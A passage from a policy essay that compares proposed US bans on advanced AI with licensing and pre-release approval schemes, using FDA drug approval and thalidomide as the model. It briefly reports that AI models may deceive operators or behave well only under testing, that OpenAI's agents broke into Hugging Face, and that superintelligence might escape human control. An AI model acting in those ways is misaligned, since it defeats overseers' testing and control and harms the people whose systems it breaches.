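Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even for internal use. If the leading models already have one of these traits, they would still be illegal after the pause ended. The department could charter only weaker models, or models that had lost the forbidden ability. The sponsors may intend this, since under the summary Sanders and Casar published, the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. The bill would therefore remain much closer to a ban than its licensing provisions suggest.

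Under the Data Center Moratorium Act, by contrast, no agency could end the moratorium. Ending it would require new laws ensuring that the federal government reviews and approves AI products before release. The laws must also prevent job losses due to AI, share the companies' wealth with the public, protect consumers from higher electricity bills, and let affected communities accept or reject each data center. The bill contains no exemptions, though companies could keep training models in their existing data centers.

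The list's demanding conditions for ending the moratorium would have little legal force. One Congress cannot bind the next, so a later Congress could repeal the moratorium without achieving any of the aims. And if states or companies achieved them all, the moratorium would still continue until Congress acted. The list is better read as a political program, with the moratorium as leverage to get it passed. Like the later bill, it calls for pre-release approval once the ban is lifted.

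Scher and colleagues say their agreement would last until AI development can proceed without the risks the agreement is meant to prevent, including human extinction, geopolitical instability and misuse by malicious actors. Read literally, that is an extremely high standard, because no one can remove the risk of misuse entirely. No single company could meet it either, because even a perfectly controllable superintelligence might frighten a rival country into a war. thezvi asks for a risk that is very low but "not zero", which a government could conceivably achieve.

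Earlier proposals left the public out of the decision to lift a ban. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drafted a worldwide moratorium modeled partly on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. It discusses holding back the most powerful systems until "experts and policymakers" are confident of their safety. The 2025 statement's second condition would give the public a veto.

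### Objections and replies

Critics point out that the 2025 statement names nobody to certify that its conditions hold. Without a certifier, a skeptical minority of scientists could keep the ban in place forever, or a government could simply declare that there is a consensus. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, made the related complaint that any workable version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign".

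Several supporters replied that a statement of principle does not need a mechanism. thezvi reports Tegmark's argument that people were right to want a ban on child labor before anyone had defined "child" or "labor". Scott Alexander also defended vague statements, saying they let people learn that others share their concern and then work out specific plans. Ball answered, correctly, that limits on child labor are far easier to put into practice. The supporters' reply is a better reason to sign the petition than to pass a law. A statute would have to name a certifier and specify what happens if the certifier never decides, a serious problem for some older bans.

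The wording of the conditions also caused a misunderstanding. Ball said that "we shouldn't do this ever" would have met with silence, and that the problem was a ban "until proven safe". This surprised Kokotajlo, who had assumed the drafters meant the conditions as a concession to people like Ball. Ball's complaint makes some sense. A permanent ban is openly a value judgment, but a conditional ban promises a route to approval, and Ball doubted that the research needed for approval could take place.

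The objection about definitions is more damaging to the Sanders and Casar bill than to the statement. No present system meets the statement's definition of superintelligence, but the bill's thresholds are lower. Reason notes that the sponsors' own press release described today's models as able to hack into computers and to "automate research to build smarter AI", both of which are traits the bill lists. In November 2026 the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, and that most of the speed-up came from using AI in research. Whether that counts as "greatly" accelerating research is debatable, but the bill also covers systems that merely automate it. People could face criminal penalties for breaking the law recklessly, even if they didn't intend to, so developers would have a strong reason to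 stay well below an unclear threshold.

The sponsors did raise one threshold. The summary they published on September 3 covered AI that matched human performance. That same day OpenAI released Astra, a model that its president, Greg Brockman, said might qualify as AGI, according to Axios. The bill that the sponsors introduced on September 23 covers systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks, as Stan describes it. Casar also told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, and has since proposed a "skinny bill" that would drop the other traits and target only recursive self-improvement. Someone would still have to define that term, which the current bill uses once without defining.

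The drafting problems stem from a dilemma over what should trigger the ban. A ban that applies only to superintelligence leaves existing products alone, but a developer may not know it has built superintelligence until after it has done so. A ban triggered by warning signs takes effect in time but also catches useful systems that might never have led to superintelligence. Supporters who think a single failure could kill everyone will accept losing those systems. The Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but did not endorse the ban and called for "a more measured approach", Roll Call reported.

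The hardest objection to answer is Ball's argument that nobody can find out whether superintelligence is safe without building much of it. If Ball is right, a ban would prevent the consensus needed to lift it. The American bill could make this worse, because a rule against possessing a system with a precursor trait would also apply to outside researchers who wanted to study how to make such systems safe, unless the law exempted them.

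One reply is that much of the work can use weaker systems. MIRI's agreement would leave current safe AI in use, and Scher lists time to develop safe practices among the main reasons for a halt. Another participant in the 2025 exchange argued that developers can prove a system safe before they build it. thezvi, though on the same side, doubts that anyone could ever prove a superintelligence safe and expects that people can at most reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Whether research on weaker systems would be enough is an empirical question. If the lessons carry over to stronger systems, a ban can last for years while the evidence builds up; otherwise, someone must be allowed to build the stronger systems under supervision.

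thezvi rejected Ball's choice between a global organization with essentially unchecked power and superintelligence as soon as possible, and the other participant noted that governments already ban technologies they consider unsafe without concentrating power in this way. That is true of bans that need no exceptions. But if a ban depends on one authorized project for its evidence, its supporters would need to explain who controls that project.

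## The case for licensing or approval before release

Supporters of licensing would let companies build systems that a ban forbids, as long as each company first shows an agency that its own system is safe enough. They agree with supporters of a ban that companies should not judge their own risks. The two sides disagree mostly about where the evidence of safety will come from, since a company can wait for others to produce it under a ban but must produce it itself to sell anything under a license.

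### Why approval produces evidence

The legal scholar Amy Kapczynski has argued that nobody knew much about how drugs worked until the FDA gave companies a reason to find out. *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), from the AI Now Institute, applies this point to AI, whose developers also understand their products poorly. The institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, thinks the FDA's main lesson is about producing information as much as about keeping products safe.

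Carpenter and Ezell explain why the power to require tests and the power to refuse approval work better together. An agency that can refuse approval strongly influences how companies test, because a badly run trial won't get a product to market. It also has to check the trials carefully, because it needs the results to make its own decision. And it usually demands more certainty than a company would, so companies test more than they would on their own.

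In a small example, a developer's model would bring a benefit of 10 and has a 5% chance of being dangerous. A dangerous model would cause harm of 1,000, but the developer would lose only 40, because that is all it owns. Safety tests cost 1 each. Each test independently catches a dangerous model half the time, and safe models always pass.

Left alone, the developer runs no tests. The first test has a 2.5% chance of catching a dangerous model, which would save the developer a net loss of 30, so the test is worth 0.75 and costs 1. An agency that refuses any risk above 1% changes the calculation. After $n$ clean tests, the chance that the model is dangerous is

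$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.5^n}{0.05 \times 0.5^n + 0.95}.$$

That is 2.6% after one test, 1.3% after two and 0.65% after three, so the developer has to run three. The three tests cut the expected harm from 50 to about 6. They cost the developer about 3, and it still expects a profit of more than 6.

The incentive also lasts beyond one application. Drug companies earn the most from their newest products, so even a profitable company depends on future approvals and wants the agency to think well of it. AI companies probably depend on their newest models at least as much. The pressure weakens once a product is on sale. Five years after a group of drugs was approved in 2008, companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had promised, according to research that Carpenter and Ezell cite. The AI Now Institute therefore considers regulation most powerful just before a product enters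 the market.

When an agency decides case by case and refuses a license, it also has to tell the company what is wrong with its product, and the company can then fix it, apply again or go to court. A class-wide ban doesn't identify any fault in a careful company's product that the company could fix or dispute. Appeals mostly correct mistaken refusals, though, because a company has no reason to appeal a mistaken approval.

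Finally, regular applications build up expertise in both the agency and the companies. The AI Now Institute credits the FDA with organizing a whole field of knowledge about drugs. Carpenter and Ezell point out that regulated companies set up compliance departments, which produce data for the agency and make the companies easier to observe. A ban with no way to apply for an exemption would create neither the agency's experience nor the companies' departments.

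### From an FDA for algorithms to a bill

Proposals to license AI go back at least to 2016, when the lawyer Andrew Tutt suggested an FDA for algorithms. They became prominent in 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked a Senate subcommittee for an agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the license away. Anderljung and colleagues proposed requiring a government license to deploy a frontier model widely, and perhaps to develop one. Stein and Dunlop also called for FDA-style approval that year. According to Carpenter and Ezell, they suggested that a regulator might have to approve what deployers do with a model as well as what its developer does.

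Later designs were more detailed. One from 2024 copied the Federal Aviation Administration's process for certifying new types of aircraft. A company would need authorization before a large training run, based on its safety measures and its estimates of the model's capabilities. During training, the company and the regulator would agree on requirements and a plan for testing each one. A model that passed would get permission for release under stated conditions. This design answers part of the case for a ban, since the first decision comes before anyone has built the dangerous system.

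By July 2024 the AI Now Institute thought that any law requiring licensing or approval before release was a distant prospect. In September 2023 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had published a framework that included licensing, but their bill two years later postponed the decision on licensing.

### The Risk Evaluation Act

The US Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would cover AI systems trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, ten times the limit for the pause in the Sanders and Casar bill. Anyone who designs, produces, owns or substantially modifies such a system would have to take part in a testing program run by the Department of Energy. The duty would begin when a developer took steps to start training. The Secretary of Energy could ask for the system's code, training data and weights, and details of how the developer trained it.

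Nobody could deploy a covered system without meeting these duties. Deployment means giving anyone outside the company access, including by publishing the model for free, so a company that cooperated with the program could keep training its model and using it internally. The penalty for a violation would be at least $1 million a day.

The bill requires developers to take part in the department's tests before releasing a model, but it doesn't require the model to pass them. If the testers found that a model deceived its operators, a developer that had handed over everything could still release it the next day. The bill therefore falls short of what Carpenter and Ezell call approval regulation. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), an article on a specialist blog, nevertheless called the bill "a de facto regulatory scheme" because of its penalties, and predicted that it would grow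 into active regulation.

The bill seems intended to lead to that. The Secretary would have to recommend a permanent system, including licensing requirements, to Congress within 360 days. The program would also develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, up to nationalization. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that can work autonomously for long stretches, match or exceed humans in most domains, and potentially modify itself in ways that could escape human control. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

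The bill would give the department 90 days to set up the program, but it sets no later starting date for the rule against deployment without taking part. Read strictly, the law would forbid deployment until the department acted, because nobody could take part in a program that did not exist. The bill also includes no new money to help the department act. A court would probably be more lenient, but a careless start date can turn even a mild testing law into a temporary ban.

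Congress had not passed the bill by February 2026, according to the entry *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in AGORA, a database of AI laws. In September 2026, the bill's two sponsors were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI legislation, as Solender reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026).

### Where drugs and AI differ

Approval may suit drugs because the drug industry has features that AI lacks. Carpenter and Ezell identify six conditions that help drug approval work, and find each doubtful for frontier models.

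| What approval needs | Drugs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A product the law can define | Usually a particular molecule | Retraining or added software can change a model's risks |
| Companies the regulator can identify | High costs and patents make them well known | Leading developers are known, but cheaper training could add many small ones |
| Tests that measure the risk | Trials can count known side effects | Nobody has a full list of the dangers |
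| Testing the regulator can observe | Companies register their drugs, and hospitals and outside scientists take part | Much of the testing is private and poorly documented |
| Development the regulator can observe | Insurers generally pay only for recognized products | Big training runs are visible, but small or foreign ones may not be |
| A supportive industry | A manageable number of companies, and doctors with professional standards | Professional standards are still at an early stage |

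Approval is hard to apply to AI models because they keep changing after it is granted. A drug company cannot change a pill's molecule and sell it under the old approval, but developers and their customers constantly alter models. Requiring a new application for every change would overwhelm the agency, while if no change required one, approval would soon mean very little. A regulator also needs to know which models are alike in order to judge whether evidence about one applies to another.

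Carpenter and Ezell consider testing and enforcement the two greatest obstacles. Before the 2008 financial crisis, regulators' stress tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. AI testers, who deliberately try to make models misbehave, can make the same mistake by checking only the scenarios they think of. Another concern is that training may teach advanced models to behave well during tests and differently afterward.

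Some of the conditions have become easier to meet since Carpenter and Ezell wrote in 2024. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators access from inside the company, and OpenAI said it would match the commitment (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). This access makes the testing more visible, although a company can withdraw a promise more easily than it can ignore a law. The access also does little to help evaluators find dangers they haven't imagined.

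Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval, but they recommend learning from lighter rules first. They note that American drug regulation began in 1906 without a veto over most drugs. But they admit that this gradual approach is flawed because the worst AI disasters may be irreversible. The AI Now Institute would apply FDA-style rules mainly to particular uses of AI, where a regulator can ask whether a product works for its purpose. For general-purpose models, it suggests looking at how financial regulators handle risks to the whole financial system. Regulating by use is sensible for a medical chatbot, but it leaves open what to do about a general model that could help someone build a weapon.

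### Objections and replies

Companies may come to control the agency that regulates them. The FDA shows how this could start. Drug companies' fees fund its reviews and give it enough staff, but it must regularly submit its budgets to those companies. The AI Now Institute also calls the movement of staff between the agency and the industry an "endemic challenge". The problem might be worse at an AI agency, because most people who know how to examine a frontier model have worked for one of a few developers or would like to. Funding the agency through taxes would remove the need for fees, but developers could still offer its staff jobs.

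Regulatory capture is a better argument for designing the agency carefully than for not having one. American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, according to Carpenter and Ezell, and nothing comparable existed for AI. Without its own examiners, a government has to rely on companies' accounts of their models. Legislators who want to know whether the condition for ending a ban has been met have to rely on those accounts too.

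Licensing may also protect large companies from competition, because they can afford lawyers, tests and long waits that would ruin a smaller rival. The AI Now Institute uses the FDA as an example of rules that hinder competition, and asks whether the licensing that Microsoft lobbied for would favor established companies. The usual reply is to exempt smaller developers, which works as long as only very expensive models are dangerous. If cheaper methods let small companies build dangerous models too, legislators will have to choose between exempting some dangerous models and making small companies bear the costs of licensing. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that approval may depend on having few companies, since an agency can oversee only a limited number.

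Delay is the most familiar complaint about drug approval, and AI companies release products much faster than drug companies do. Lau and colleagues report that by September 28, 2026, less than four weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI had a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it decided not to release because of safety concerns. A one-year review would finish long after the model was out of date.

Hiring more reviewers would help less than one might expect. Carpenter and Ezell observe that the main cost of drug approval comes from the experiments before the decision. Drug regulators sometimes shorten these experiments by accepting an early sign, such as a shrinking tumor, in place of proof that patients live longer. AI has no well-established early sign of catastrophic risk, and until it does, a fast approval system will probably be lax.

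Licensing also creates a political danger, because an official who can withhold permission can punish a company for criticizing the government or demand changes to what a chatbot tells users about an election. The official may only need to leave the application undecided. A deadline after which the company can go ahead would prevent this, but it would also let a dangerous model through whenever the agency was short of staff. A class-wide ban without exemptions is harder to use for favoritism because it treats everyone alike.

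### Doing without advance permission

Some critics think companies should not need advance permission at all. In a 2023 article quoted by the AI Now Institute, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, and Neil Chilson called AI licensing part of "a dangerous regulatory recipe for technological stagnation". They feared it would cost the United States its lead in computing. On their view, it hardly matters whether a conditional ban and a license are equivalent, because both wrongly make a new product illegal until an official is satisfied.

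Carpenter and Ezell report that libertarian writers would instead rely on self-regulation, intellectual property law, duties of care and lawsuits over harm. Lawsuits have the advantage that they don't require a forecast of how dangerous a model is and don't burden safe products. If courts could make the developer in the earlier example pay for the full harm of 1,000, it would choose to run five tests, two more than the agency demanded.

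But that developer owns only 40, so the threat of a larger penalty does not deter it any further. This is the main weakness of liability for catastrophes, which could easily cost more than any company is worth. Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap, although an insurer that refused to cover a risky model would in effect be refusing it a license. Victims would also have to prove that the model caused their loss, which the AI Now Institute considers a significant barrier. Thierer and Chilson opposed expanded liability, along with compulsory audits and impact statements.

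The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Representative Jay Obernolte introduced on July 23, centers on audits and disclosure. It came out of a broader draft called the Great American AI Act, according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). The FRONTIER Act's five original cosponsors include Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

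The bill applies to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, and the duties grow with the size of the company. A "large" developer, with at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years and revenue above $50 million, would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and pay for a yearly audit. It would also have to register before developing or deploying a frontier model. But the government could not refuse a registration, and the fine for not registering would be $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which is small for a company of that size.

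"Very large" developers, with at least $10 billion in AI spending and revenue above $5 billion, would also have to hire an independent verification organization. The bill would license these verifiers instead of the developers. A verifier would get access to confidential material and report at least every six months on whether the company was reducing catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The bill counts risk as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. This is close to comparing $pH$ with $(1-p)B$ to decide between refusal and approval.

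A verifier could recommend changes and then judge the developer's response inadequate, but it could not stop a release. The developer would have to pass the verifier's opinion on to the Department of Commerce. It would publish only a summary and a redacted copy of the verifier's assessment. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

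Such an emergency order would be a small conditional ban. It would have to state the criteria for ending it, and the Secretary would have to lift it once those criteria were met or the danger had passed. A developer could apply to have it lifted and get an answer within 14 days. A provisional order would lapse after at most 45 days, and a final order after 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it on the basis of a new finding. At a hearing, the government would have to justify the order. The model would therefore become available again by default, unlike under most bans and licenses.

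These rules also limit political misuse, though not completely. Except on constitutional claims, courts could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, and a few weeks off the market could seriously damage a company. Safety advocates worry more that the government would fail to act in time. It would have to recognize an imminent catastrophe and act before it happened, which is difficult if the catastrophe itself is the first clear sign.

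The verifiers' incentives are mixed. Developers would choose their verifiers, which rewards leniency. But a verifier would lose its license if models it had approved turned out to be unsafe, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. The bill relies most on verifiers, yet it would make them immune from lawsuits over catastrophes except in cases of willful misconduct.

OpenAI supports parts of the bill, the first time the company has backed a federal requirement for outside assessment, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. A safety group thought the June draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The bill would also block new state obligations on the same subjects. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section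 Summary* names safety laws in California, New York and Illinois as the targets. California has taken a similar approach to auditing, with laws signed in September 2026 to certify independent AI evaluators and register auditors.

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models to the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). AI legislation was moving slowly in Congress. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety had stalled by the end of September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). A Republican objection then blocked an AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner (Belmore,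 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

### Where the three views part

People who think a conditional ban and a license are the same, people who prefer the ban and people who prefer the license disagree about six main points:

1. Who must act. A license makes the company produce evidence and the agency answer it, while a ban may leave both jobs to nobody in particular.
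2. Whether bans become licenses. If they usually do, the choice between them matters mainly at the start.
3. What ends a pause. It could be evidence of safety, but it could also be a deadline, a new agency or a change of government.
4. Whether an unmet condition makes a ban permanent. Supporters of licensing see this as a failure, while some supporters of a ban on superintelligence would accept it.
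5. How governments use such powers over AI. Officials might stop only dangerous models, approve almost everything, or favor their friends.
6. Whether anyone can write and test a safety condition for AI. Without a usable test, a license and a ban could both block every model, or approve models for reasons that have little to do with safety.

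## How US drug approval assigns the burden of proof

American drug law is a good test of the first point because Congress has tried two versions of the same license. From 1938 to 1962, a company could sell a new drug after a waiting period unless the FDA objected. Since 1962, companies have had to wait for FDA approval.

### Two versions of one license

Before 1938, a company could sell a drug without showing that it was safe. In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company dissolved sulfanilamide, a drug for bacterial infections, in a sweetened solvent similar to antifreeze. The mixture killed 107 people, many of them children. The company was fined $26,100, and Bren (2001) recounts that the government could fine it only for misbranding, because the product was sold as an "elixir", which by definition contains alcohol, and it had none.

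Congress responded by banning the sale of any new drug without an application in effect. The company had to submit full reports of its safety tests. The application took effect on the 60th day after filing unless officials refused it or postponed the date, to the 180th day at the latest.

The 1938 law already put the burden of proof on the company. Officials could refuse an application if the tests were inadequate, if the results did not show the drug to be safe, or if they had too little information to tell. Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* incorrectly describes the government as having to prove a drug dangerous under this system. But if the FDA did not act within sixty days, a company could start selling its drug, however weak its evidence.

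The burden of proof and the default outcome are therefore separate choices. Congress's *Drug Amendments of 1962* left the burden with the company but reversed the default. Under the current text, in the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, "no person shall introduce" a new drug into interstate commerce "unless an approval of an application" is in effect. The FDA has 180 days, or longer if the company agrees, to approve the drug or offer the company a hearing. If the FDA does neither in that time, it breaks the law, but the drug stays off the market.

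The amendments also made the burden heavier. In addition to showing that its drug was safe, a company now had to provide "substantial evidence" that it worked. Congress defined this as adequate and well-controlled investigations by qualified experts, so praise from doctors who had tried the drug would not be enough.

In return, the company got something close to a right to approval, because the FDA must approve the drug if none of the listed grounds for refusal applies. In the German terms described earlier, this is closer to a building permit than to an exception for LSD, although officials have plenty of room for judgment in deciding what counts as substantial evidence.

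### Thalidomide and the sixty-day clock

In September 1960 the Richardson-Merrell company of Cincinnati applied to sell thalidomide, a sleeping pill already popular in Europe. FDA supervisors expected the application to be easy, so they gave it to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had worked at the agency for a month.

Kelsey later explained in an oral history for the FDA that a company could put its drug on the market if the reviewers had no objection or forgot that sixty days had passed. Reviewers got a reminder on the fifty-ninth day, but Kelsey had heard that a drug once got through because somebody missed the date.

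Reviewers could delay the sixty-day deadline by writing to the company that its application was incomplete. The letter had to list the faults. The application then counted as withdrawn, Bren explains, and the sixty days began again when the company resubmitted it with more data. A chemist, a pharmacologist and a medical officer each examined the file, and any one of them could delay it. All three found problems with thalidomide. Kelsey thought most of the clinical reports were more like testimonials than scientific studies, and the chemist, who could read German, found mistakes in the company's translations.

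Early in 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the British Medical Journal about patients who had developed painful nerve damage after taking thalidomide for a long time. She asked the company about the nerve damage and about what months of exposure might do to a fetus. The company had studied the drug only in late pregnancy. It was willing to put a warning on the label but not to run a new study. Its representative telephoned and visited repeatedly, and complained to Kelsey's superiors that she was unreasonable. The company especially wanted to start selling the drug by Christmas, when sleeping pills sold best.

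On November 30, 1961, Richardson-Merrell told the FDA that the German manufacturer of thalidomide was withdrawing the drug because of a possible link to birth defects. By then, enough time had passed for a sixty-day review period to expire seven times. Richardson-Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962. Thalidomide deformed an estimated 10,000 or more children worldwide.

Kelsey admitted that the news surprised her. The reviewers had not predicted missing arms and legs, and they objected largely because there was no evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy. An official who had to prove harm would have had no evidence of birth defects until the drug had been on sale for about a year. The burden of proof was therefore the main reason thalidomide stayed off the market. The default favored approval, and Kelsey overcame it through stubbornness and a rule about incomplete applications.

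Thalidomide still reached American patients, because the 1938 law let companies supply unapproved drugs to experts for research. Richardson-Merrell distributed more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,000 doctors, who gave them to nearly 20,000 patients, several hundred of them pregnant. Bren reports that 17 children were born in the United States with deformities linked to the drug. According to Kelsey, the company had told some doctors that the drug would soon be on the market and that they did not need to bother much with records. The FDA had a list of only thirty or forty investigators and learned how widely the company had distributed the pills only after the drug's withdrawal.

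So the ban on sales held, but harm came through a loose exemption for research, which the 1962 amendments tightened. The government could now require reports of animal tests before anyone tried a drug on people, signed promises from doctors to personally supervise the patients, and proper records. Researchers also had to get patients' consent, with some exceptions. The new rule on effectiveness had less to do with the disaster, since thalidomide did help people sleep.

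Thalidomide is a good argument for making companies prove safety, but the case is famous because the reviewer turned out to be right. Patients who die while a good drug awaits approval rarely make the news. No single case can show whether the stricter default saves lives overall, because that depends on how many good drugs it delays and for how long.

### The path a drug follows today

After testing a drug on animals, a company sends the FDA an investigational application describing the planned human trial, the drug's chemistry and manufacture, and the results so far. The trial may begin thirty days after the FDA receives the application unless the agency objects, so the company does not need explicit approval at this stage.

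The FDA can stop a trial before or after it begins by imposing a *clinical hold*. The main ground is an unreasonable risk to the participants, given how ill they already are and who is running the trial. The agency must give its reasons in writing, and must answer within thirty days if the company asks it to lift the hold.

Drugs usually go through three phases of human testing before approval. Carpenter and Ezell describe Phase I as a check for basic toxicity in people without the disease. Phases II and III test safety and effectiveness in patients who have it.

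A company can ask to meet the FDA and agree on the design and size of the main trials. Once testing begins, the FDA can change the written agreement only with the company's consent or if the head of the reviewing division identifies a substantial scientific issue that is essential to judging the drug. The company therefore knows what evidence it needs before it pays for the trials. Most of the proposed AI bans lack this advantage. For example, nobody has said what would count as scientific consensus on superintelligence.

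After the trials, the company applies to sell the drug. The application covers all the safety and effectiveness studies, the ingredients, the manufacturing methods and the proposed label. If the FDA refuses the application, the company can have a hearing and then appeal to a federal court within sixty days. The court must accept the agency's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them, so a company has a much better chance of winning on procedure than on science.

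During the trials, the law allows supervised research on the drug but not its sale. Drug law therefore avoids the problem Dean Ball raised about a ban on superintelligence, which is that the ban would prevent the research needed to lift it.

The default changes again after approval, because the drug stays on sale unless the FDA acts. To withdraw an approval, the agency must normally give notice, offer a hearing and make a finding based on experience or new information. It can withdraw approval without proving harm if new evidence, taken together with the old, means the drug is no longer shown to be safe or no longer has substantial evidence that it works. If there is an imminent hazard to public health, only the Secretary of Health and Human Services, or an acting Secretary, can suspend approval at once and leave the hearing until afterward.

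| Decision | If the FDA does nothing | What would change that |
|---|---|---|
| Application to sell a drug, 1938–1962 | Sale becomes legal after 60 days | A finding that the company has not shown the drug to be safe |
| Application to start a human trial, today | The trial may begin after 30 days | A finding of unreasonable risk to participants |
| Application to sell a drug, today | Sale stays illegal | Approval, on evidence of safety and effectiveness |
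| Withdrawal of an approved drug | Sale continues | A finding that the drug is unsafe, or no longer shown to be safe or effective |

These defaults make sense for most drugs. A trial exposes a limited number of people, who have usually agreed to take part, and doctors can stop it if something goes wrong. A drug on general sale may reach millions of people before anyone notices a rare side effect. Withdrawal is the weak stage, because delay then helps the company. Kelsey called withdrawing an approval "quite a tedious procedure" and thought it much better to find the problems first. The AI Now Institute points out that doctors can decline to recommend a drug they think unhelpful and insurers can decline to pay for it, which gives patients some protection beyond the FDA's.

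### Slow decisions and rushed ones

An agency that can block a product by doing nothing has less reason to hurry. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues write that from the 1970s to the 1990s, critics complained mainly that the FDA was slow to approve drugs, and less that it rejected them. They also write that the agency faced no time constraints on its reviews in the two decades before 1992. The 180-day rule was in the statute all along, so it evidently constrained the agency very little, and a deadline has little effect if officials face no consequences for missing it.

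In 1992 the FDA agreed to target dates for its decisions in return for industry fees that help fund its reviews. The target is six months for drugs that promise an important medical advance and, since 1997, ten months for most others. For drugs with a new active ingredient, this period now starts after a sixty-day check of the application, so an ordinary review takes about a year from submission.

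Missing a target date no longer results in automatic approval, as it did in 1960, but it embarrasses the agency and could cost it money when Congress next renews the fees. Carpenter and colleagues point out that everyone can see a missed deadline immediately, while the damage from a poor decision is uncertain and may take years to appear. An official short of time therefore has some reason to approve a drug that deserves another month of study.

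Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn looked for signs of this in drugs approved between 1993 and 2005. They compared drugs approved shortly before a deadline with all the others, counting how many in each group later had a severe safety problem. A problem counted as severe if the drug left the market or got a "black box", the most serious warning on a US drug label. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reported in 2008 that the corrected rates were 15% of 88 near-deadline drugs and 5% of 226 others.

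Those percentages amount to about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. A gap that large between the rates would rarely arise by chance. If the deadlines caused all of it, they led to about nine additional drugs with severe problems in thirteen years. With so few drugs, mistakes in the data matter. The rates in the original study were 14% and 3%, but the FDA found errors in it. Carpenter admitted missing four or five black-box warnings, but said that many were also missing from the FDA's own records.

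The 2012 study by Carpenter and colleagues covered a longer period and more kinds of problems, including safety alerts and major label changes. Approvals again clustered just before the deadlines, and those drugs again had more problems. Records of the FDA's advisory committees suggested that a deadline may cut short the work done in the last weeks of a review, when officials settle the wording of the label and the plan for managing the drug's risks.

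Another explanation is that a difficult application takes longer to review, so it is more likely to reach the deadline, and a drug that was hard to judge may cause more problems whenever the FDA approves it. In *Time Enough for Safety*, a reply to the 2012 study, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argue that the study omits obvious confounding variables and contains clear data errors. Nardinelli was an economist at the FDA, which had a reputation to defend, but the criticism is reasonable. Carpenter and colleagues did compare drugs matched on other characteristics, but matching helps only with recorded differences.

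Research on informal deadlines makes the difficulty explanation somewhat less convincing. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that approvals surge in December, at the ends of months and before national holidays, and that drugs approved at those times have more adverse effects. It is hard to see why the riskiest applications would be ready just before a holiday, and a simpler explanation is that officials try to finish pending work by these dates.

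There is decent but not conclusive evidence that time pressure lowers the quality of approvals. It does not show that deadlines do more harm than good, because, as Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge, getting useful drugs to patients sooner could be worth the additional safety problems. The evidence suggests that changing the legal default is only part of the solution, because officials also respond to whatever their superiors and Congress can easily count.

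### How much proof to require

Economists and political scientists have modeled drug approval mathematically. In Carpenter's model, the regulator watches the evidence come in and decides when to stop waiting. Each additional month gives a better estimate of whether the drug is good, but patients go without it in the meantime. The regulator should approve the drug once the evidence is so favorable that learning more is not worth the delay. Some delay is therefore sensible even for an unbiased regulator with plenty of staff.

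In Henry and Ottaviani's model, the company pays for the research and decides when to stop. It stops once the results are either good enough to persuade the regulator or so poor that continuing would cost more than the company could expect to earn. The regulator sets the standard, but the company's response to it determines how many drugs reach a decision.

A simple version shows why that matters. Suppose that half of all new drugs are good. Each study comes out favorable two-thirds of the time for a good drug and one-third of the time for a bad one. Each favorable result then doubles the odds that the drug is good, and each unfavorable one halves them. If a drug has $k$ more favorable results than unfavorable ones, the probability that it is good is

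$$\frac{2^k}{2^k+1}.$$

A regulator that approves a drug once favorable results outnumber unfavorable ones by two accepts an 80% probability that the drug is good. Waiting for a lead of four raises that probability to about 94%. The table shows the consequences of each threshold, depending on how far behind a drug must fall before the company abandons it.

| Lead needed for approval | Company gives up when behind by | Good drugs approved | Bad drugs approved | Average studies on a good drug |
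|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 80% | 20% | 3.6 |
| 4 | 2 | 76% | 4.8% | 7.7 |
| 4 | 1 | 52% | 3.2% | 4.7 |

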